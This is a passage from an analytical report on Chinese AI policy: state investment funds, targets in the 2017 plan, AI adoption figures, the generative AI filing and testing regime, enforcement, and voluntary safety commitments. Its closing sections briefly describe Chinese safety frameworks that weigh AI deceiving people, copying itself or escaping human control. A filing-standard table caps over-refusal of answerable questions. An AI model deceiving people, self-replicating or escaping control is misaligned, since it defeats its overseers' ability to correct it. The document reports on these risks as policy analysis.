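| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11.00 | 4.76 | 43% | Luong and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2,107 | 12.84 | 6.51 | 51% | CSET |
| End of 2024 | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 | 62% | Wang |

The last rise in the share came from a fall in the combined target, as the funds had slightly less money in 2024 than in 2022. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures leave out infrastructure partnerships. They also count money that investors have committed, not money they have paid in. Funds may not invest the money they raise. In 2021, only 26% of the funds had reached their targets, and about a third had made at least one investment.

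Acharya and Arnold identified 48 guidance funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion, but estimated that they spent only $2 billion to $8 billion on AI in 2018, or roughly 1% of those targets at most. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets by late 2018, which would leave the 48 funds with $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that each year, as the unusually fast national chip fund did, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold counted only part of this as AI spending because most of the funds covered many technologies.

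That estimate may be too low. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, a larger share than Acharya and Arnold assumed, though "AI-related" can be defined broadly. The biggest central funds are also more reliable than the average fund. The national chip fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, above its target of 120 billion, and helped build up the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC. A forecaster who reads about a new city fund should probably expect about half the announced sum, spread over up to ten years, but should apply a smaller discount to a fund backed by the finance ministry.

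### Scoring the 2017 plan

The 2017 plan's targets for industry size are the easiest to check. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set them for a "core" AI industry and for the related industries that it would drive:

| Deadline | Core AI industry | Related industries | Result for the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | Very probably met |
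| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 1.2 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Already exceeded in 2025, on MIIT's count |

The 2025 result comes from MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, quoted in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That the industry had reached 150 billion yuan by 2020 is an inference from this result. If it had been smaller, it would have needed to grow by more than 50% a year on average to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025. Even during a boom, it grew by about 40% in 2025, according to Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026).

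All this assumes that the definition of the core AI industry stayed the same, which is hard to confirm. The State Council set the 2017 targets without listing what counted as core, and Li gave no definition when he announced the result. If the category includes AI chips and computing centres, it could have grown enormously even if AI software grew little.

Even so, the 2025 target was probably met. MIIT's figure is three times the target, so the true figure would fall short only if a broader definition accounted for more than two-thirds of MIIT's total. The claim about 2030 is much less certain because a modest change in definition could account for the whole 20% margin. Future comparisons may be harder still because the State Council now refers to the "core industries of the intelligent economy", which could cover more. Chongqing has already used the label for a 2030 target of 250 billion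 yuan.

The plan's other goals were less exact, and the results are mixed. For 2020, the State Council wanted China's AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels", which is too vague to measure. For 2025, it wanted some technologies and applications to lead the world, and Chinese open models make it reasonable to say this goal was met. It also wanted an initial set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessments. This goal was easier because the government could write them itself, and China had them by 2025.

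But AI was also supposed to be the "main driving force" of industrial upgrading by 2025. At the end of that year, just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI at all, so China almost certainly missed that goal.

### Did the plan cause the growth?

The best evidence that the plan added to the growth is the surge in investment around the time it appeared. China's share of global equity investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). However, the State Council didn't publish the plan until late July 2017, so part of the surge came before it. Venture capital was already expanding quickly, and the economy was growing by about 6.5% a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

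The later figures fit the plan even less well. According to data Sheehan cites, private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024. The core industry still exceeded its targets, and much of its recent growth followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which the drafters could not have planned for.

The plan may still have helped indirectly. Sheehan saw AI research and university programmes expand greatly after 2017, and some of the people they trained were probably available when the generative AI boom began. But he has come to suspect that China's technology boom of the 2010s was as much a product of the wider economic boom as a cause of it.

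### Capability is not the same as adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has long argued that ambitious plans don't prove capability. In his 2018 report *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, he scored countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, giving China 17 points and the United States 33. In December 2024, on The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he still described China as a "fast follower" and called the belief that it was about to overtake the United States an illusion.

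DeepSeek's rise to prominence a few weeks later made that view less popular. As of late 2026, Chinese companies produce the best open models but remain some months behind the strongest American models, which are closed. "Fast follower" is still accurate, though the gap is now small.

Chinese models do even better on measures of use. Wang reports that in February 2026 they processed more text than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The next month they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. These figures partly reflect price, since developers have a reason to choose free or cheap models.

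Ding's more recent *China's AI Implementation Gap* distinguishes a country's capacity to produce new advances from its capacity to spread them through the economy. The second matters more for general-purpose technologies such as electricity or AI, because most of the gains come from their use in many industries. Ding thinks China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and points to its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. If he is right, someone who judges China by its best models will overestimate how much AI adds to its growth. He told the US Senate that this argument concerns economic competition and applies less to other ways in which AI affects national security (Ding 2023).

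Sheehan disagrees with Ding about China's record, and thinks the country has done "a pretty amazing job" over the past 20 years of using widespread adoption to move into more advanced industries, first in manufacturing and then through internet services. Part of the dispute is about which technologies are a good guide to AI. A restaurant could join a delivery platform in an afternoon, but a factory that wants AI to control its production line may have to reorganise its data, machines and staff. Sheehan accepts that the factory's task is much harder, so he and Ding expect similar difficulties in the near term.

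Wang argues, more optimistically, that wasteful competition can speed up adoption. By mid-2023, China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. The resulting price war cut the cost of using models through APIs by more than 90%, which hurt investors but helped users. Use of models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025 was nearly five times the total for all of 2024. Adoption was already accelerating before the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions.

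### The 70% and 90% targets

The State Council's best-known adoption targets are in its AI Plus opinions, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). The Chinese text says the penetration rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The sentence doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, companies, devices or something else. Singer took the 2030 target to mean applications across 90% of large parts of the economy. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, and got a variety of answers.

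In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati calls the targets "aspirational goals rather than actionable KPIs" (performance measures that officials could work to) and reads them as signals to officials and companies. Sheehan similarly calls them "more gestural than actual", but also "borderline impossible" to hit. His second claim is less convincing, because officials can easily declare success on a target that nobody has defined.

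Local governments are copying the targets anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target in almost the same words and instructs the city's districts and departments to carry out the plan.

### The 2025 doubts about money

In the weeks after the opinions appeared, Sheehan and Scott Singer, his colleague at Carnegie, predicted that the opinions would fall short for lack of money. Local governments had lost much of their income from land sales. Sheehan cites estimates that fiscal revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and some local governments had stopped paying staff and contractors on time. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reported similar doubts among other experts.

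Private investors were not filling the gap. Sheehan's data show $5.7 billion of investment in Chinese AI companies from January to early September 2025. Singer gives $4.7 billion for the second quarter alone, the lowest in a decade, so he must be using a broader count. Both saw a depressed market. Sheehan thought that years of unpredictable regulation had also eroded investors' trust in the government. Singer stressed how long development takes. A hospital, for example, may need years to get an AI system working safely with its records and routines, and few investors were willing to wait.

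Evidence since then supports them on private money but less so on the total. State investors had already supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang. In 2025 the central government added two large funds, one with 60 billion yuan for AI and the other with 100 billion for AI and other priority technologies. Robotics startups raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, mostly before the opinions could have had much effect. Unitree, a robot maker with both state and private backers, has since applied to list in Shanghai at a target valuation of 42 billion yuan. Sheehan had allowed for something like this in his optimistic scenario, in which a stronger stock market lets investors cash out and so gives them a reason to return.

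The evidence better supports Singer's point about time. National funds may plan for 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that the local officials and fund managers below them usually want results within three to five. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back if a company misses a target, such as a date for going public. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. Much of the new money has gone to companies that make robots and models, which does little to help hospitals or factories that can't afford to install them.

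Sheehan's two-year forecast runs until the second half of 2027. So far, the state has replaced more of the missing private money than he and Singer expected, but it has not solved the problem of paying for slow, difficult installation.

### Is AI adoption 80% or 30%?

Two official figures for AI adoption from 2026 seem to conflict. On December 1, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported NDRC data that AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had passed 80%. MIIT's figure for manufacturers is just over 30%.

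MIIT's figure is the share of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) that had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The NDRC's announcement doesn't define "key industries" or "penetration", but both figures could be correct. Suppose a country has ten key industries with 100 companies each, and 40 companies in each of eight industries use AI and none in the other two do. Counting industries with some AI use gives 80%, while counting companies gives 32%. The NDRC's key industries may also include sectors such as finance, where AI is easier to adopt than in a factory.

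Economic Daily reports that AI had reached 34.2% of larger manufacturers' "key scenarios" in the first half of 2026, which seems to count uses such as product design or testing rather than companies. It also reports that 10.6% of these companies were using large models by the end of September. It still put the share using any kind of AI at "over 30%", the same wording MIIT's minister used for the end of 2025. That wording could cover a rise of several points, but it doesn't suggest a sudden jump in the first year of AI Plus.

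Government researchers describe the same difficulties as the foreign sceptics. Yang Chao, of the State Council's research centre, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that manufacturing presents bigger obstacles than the models themselves. Factories have strict requirements for data and reliability, their production processes vary widely, and projects often cost too much to repeat at scale.

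By the NDRC's count, officials could say that China has already passed the 70% target for 2027, but by MIIT's count of manufacturers, it is less than halfway there. Arcesati suggests looking at output per worker in each industry instead, which would at least show whether companies that have adopted AI are benefiting from it.

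## How far the generative AI rules and safety documents bind companies

A company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public without completing a filing violates the generative AI measures, and officials can take the chatbot offline. The content bans behind that filing are as close as AI policy comes to Ang's red directives. Companies can't violate the 90% adoption target, because nobody has defined it.

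### Can the Party ignore its own rules?

China's AI rules bind companies, although foreign analysts have often dismissed them on the grounds that Xi and the Party can disregard them whenever they like. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, accepts that there is some truth in this objection but argues that the specific requirements still change how companies build and run AI in China, and so affect the products that China exports.

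Sheehan's best evidence comes from food delivery. In 2021 the CAC told platforms to protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms, without saying how. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm then became a top priority. The delivery company Meituan stated in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of each delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, does not claim that drivers are better off, since anecdotal evidence suggests their work is still gruelling. Other clauses had less effect. The Carnegie Endowment reports that platforms added switches for turning off recommendations, but that an order to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce.

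The state's actions outside its rules give the sceptics a better argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. The generative AI measures provide for none of this. Someone who reads only the rules therefore learns the minimum the state demands of a company, and could badly underestimate how much more it can demand.

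### How a complaint becomes a rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rule-making as a "policy funnel". An event creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials see it. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Issues can move back and forth between these stages. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had edited the AI rules himself.

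The clause protecting delivery drivers went through most of the funnel in little more than a year. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, drawing partly on the work of Chinese sociologists, published an exposé of how algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights. The article went viral and state media joined the criticism. By the end of 2021 the CAC had added protections for these workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason.

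Companies can influence the rules too, though not always to their advantage. Tencent's research institute proposed the neutral term "deep synthesis" in 2020 because it thought "deepfake" stigmatised a promising technology. The CAC adopted the term along with a much broader definition that covered AI-generated text as well as face-swapping, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under regulation.

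One CAC bureau usually writes the first draft, and officials may consult more than 100 outside experts on a single rule. The draft goes to other bureaus and ministries both before and after the CAC publishes it for comment. Ministries that co-sign the final version can add their own concerns. A ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, for example, probably came from the market regulator.

The content of Chinese AI rules is easier to predict than that of the big plans, because forecasters can read the draft and the public criticism of it months in advance. The timing is harder to predict. In June 2023 the State Council announced preparations for a national AI law, and Sheehan expected one in the years ahead, but the government then put it off. In July 2026 the NDRC was still promising to speed up the work, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

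### A strict draft and a softer rule

The CAC's April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have been very hard to obey. It made providers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which for a large model means text from millions of websites. It also required output to be true and accurate, though nobody knew how to stop language models from making things up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* adds that providers had to guarantee that their data sources were legal, which brought copyright and privacy law into model training.

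Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied more quietly. The final text, published that July, replaced the duty to guarantee accuracy with a duty to take effective steps to improve it. The CAC dropped both a three-month deadline for retraining models that had produced banned content and the measures' own fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The CAC also stated that the measures do not cover companies and research institutes that offer no generative AI service to the public in China.

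Officials gave way on requirements that were technically impossible or commercially damaging, but kept the bans on political content, which the Party cared about most. The NDRC signed second, after the CAC, which the Carnegie Endowment takes as a sign that economic planners had gained influence. Carnegie also sees a longer cycle in which leaders loosen control of technology companies when China seems to be behind, as it did just after ChatGPT's release, and tighten it when China seems strong.

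### What a company files

The filing requirement covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot and image generator. It applies regardless of the company's nationality, according to the law firm White & Case's regulatory tracker. Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Internal tools and unreleased research models are exempt, but the boundary is unclear, and officials have sometimes required filings for products meant only for business customers.

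The most detailed account of the process is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, interviewed Chinese lawyers in mid-2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality. For a public-facing model, it then submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can test the model before launch.

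The self-assessment follows a technical standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its February 2024 version, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set these minimums for human checks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
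| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The committee listed 31 risks to test for, including subversion of state power, discrimination and theft of trade secrets. Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything remotely political. A recommended national standard replaced this version in November 2025.

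Officials, or possibly contractors, then run their own tests. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices decide anything or only pass the documents to Beijing, and practice may differ between provinces. The sources agreed that political content matters most. A company can't formally fail. It adjusts the model and tries again until the CAC is satisfied, and until then it can't lawfully offer the service to the public.

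### Licence or registration?

In 2023 the process nearly blocked public releases. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when regulators cleared a first group of chatbots. Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Another leading scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, took the opposite view, citing lawyers who said many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices.

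Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots, because officials tested those before launch and could hold them back. Zhang's description fits much of what came later. The CAC now lets an app that only calls an already filed model register with a local CAC office. AppInChina, which sells filing services, says in its guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that companies that fine-tune or host a model themselves still need the full filing. The CAC has therefore kept something close to a licence for models but exempted most of the apps built on them from it.

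The number of full filings has risen every year:

| Period | New services filed |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 |
| 2025 | 446 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 |

The first two figures come from the Carnegie Endowment and the third from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last is the difference between MLex's total for the end of 2025 and the latest official total. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed filings and another 955 apps or functions had registered locally by October 31, 2026.

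The CAC has cleared about 50 services a month in 2026, so it is not stopping the industry. But it publishes only successful registrations, so its figures leave out companies that waited a year, gave up or launched abroad instead. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, about 45% of which had registered. The rest had not necessarily been turned away, since 60 of the 305 belonged to academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

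### Who gets punished

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled models among its first targets. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total includes products with missing labels or weak content filters, so it doesn't show how many had skipped a filing. Huawei also added a check for filings to its app store. This may matter more than many fines, because an app that isn't in the store has few users.

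The second phase focused on content such as fake disaster videos and celebrity impersonations. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps. Those that refused to make corrections faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

Individual cases suggest the penalty for skipping an assessment is mild. In September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, two of which concerned generative AI, in a notice that Xinhua carried. A company in Jiangsu had not carried out a security assessment for two websites that passed users' questions to several developers' models. It received a warning and an order to correct the problem. A company in Sichuan had to take its chatbot and image generator offline because it had neither labelled the output nor carried out an assessment. A hospital on the same list was treated more harshly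 for leaving patient records exposed. The hospital and the manager responsible were both fined.

These records can't show whether officials enforce the rules selectively. The CAC withheld the names of all ten organisations. Xinhua's July report names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and other large companies, but only as examples of good compliance. Large companies may comply better, since they can afford the staff, or officials may settle problems with them in private. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on each company's refusals, waiting times and private orders, none of which the CAC publishes.

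### Did the rules hold China's labs back?

In June 2023, before the CAC had softened its draft rules, Helen Toner of CSET, the investor Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. They were responding to technology executives who had warned that regulation would hand that lead to China. They argued that Chinese labs were weaker than they looked because they relied heavily on American research, had trouble getting advanced chips and faced heavier regulation at home than American labs did.

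Part of the argument weakened within weeks, when the final measures came out much less restrictive than the draft. Zhang's description of light local registration weakens it further. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance, replies more broadly in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. She points out that Chinese developers produced DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under these rules, and concludes that regulation has not stopped them from keeping up and at times leading.

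Some evidence still suggests that the rules burden companies. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Chinese labs have to comply with more regulations than their foreign competitors. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* found that large companies made up 40% of the companies on two early lists of registered algorithms, more than any other size group. It cites this as a sign that the system favours companies with big compliance teams. The figure is weak evidence, because large companies may also have built a large share of the products.

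The models Chinese labs have released since 2023 suggest that regulation has not kept China far behind. The rules may still have slowed the labs, but nobody knows by how much. The damage was limited partly because the measures apply when a company opens a service to the public. A lab can train a model, test it internally and improve it for months without filing anything.

The policy conclusion has held up better than the premise. If Chinese labs could come within months of the frontier while submitting their chatbots for government testing, the United States could probably require something similar without losing its lead. But it can't count on Chinese regulation to slow China down. China's experience also provides little evidence about rules that restrict training itself, which could set a lab back far more than a delayed launch.

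### Safety promises without penalties

China's best-known documents on severe AI risks, such as weapons development or loss of human control, impose no legal duties on companies. The nearest thing to an obligation is a set of promises that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made in December 2024. They agreed to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and set up internal safety teams. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds these promises strikingly similar to those that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The main omission from the Chinese list is any commitment to set red lines for dangerous capabilities or to say what the companies would do on reaching one.

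Singer takes the promises seriously because an industry alliance guided by MIIT organised them, and the alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The follow-up has been modest so far. A reader disputing a sceptical article on AI Frontiers pointed out in a comment that DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments. But these accounts were self-reported, and companies face no penalty for breaking their promises.

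The AI Safety Governance Framework's advice can more easily become binding rules, because TC260 published both the framework and the standard used for filings. The first version, in September 2024, already discussed biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that AI could escape human control. The revision a year later added principles for grading risks and gave more attention to open models and loss of control. Both versions are voluntary. The framework's advice on labelling AI-generated content became mandatory in 2025, but that change owed little to the framework, because the CAC had required some labels since its deep synthesis rules of 2022.

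Severe risks appear in the filing standard only as advice. TC260's introduction to the 2024 version advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for people using AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks that companies had to test for covers these dangers, so a model could pass every numerical test without anyone checking whether it would help make a pathogen.

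Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has done more of that checking. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found none over a red line, though it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework and tests are more specific than anything in the companies' commitments. But Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, sees little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also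 builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors.

In July 2026 Xi spoke at that conference for the first time and made safety one of his main themes. Triolo called the safety remarks groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Loke notes that Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which overlaps with the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. The speech does not bind companies, but officials treat such remarks as guidance. Later that month the Politburo called for a better system of AI governance and the NDRC made its promise about the AI law, though both may have been planned before the speech.

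Triolo reads all this as sincere. He sees a growing network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies, including the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association's creation a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. Alvin Wang Graylin left the same conference with a different impression. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Labs told him that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. On that evidence, the safety documents are mainly signals to foreign governments that China is a responsible power, and to domestic officials that the subject is worth studying.

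Both men could be right about the people they met, since the scientists who worry about catastrophe do not run the filing system. Graylin's account is the better guide to what companies must do today, because labs that treat safety as compliance will test for whatever the filing requires. If the filing standard set a pass mark for dangerous capabilities, it would probably change these labs' behaviour more than further promises would.
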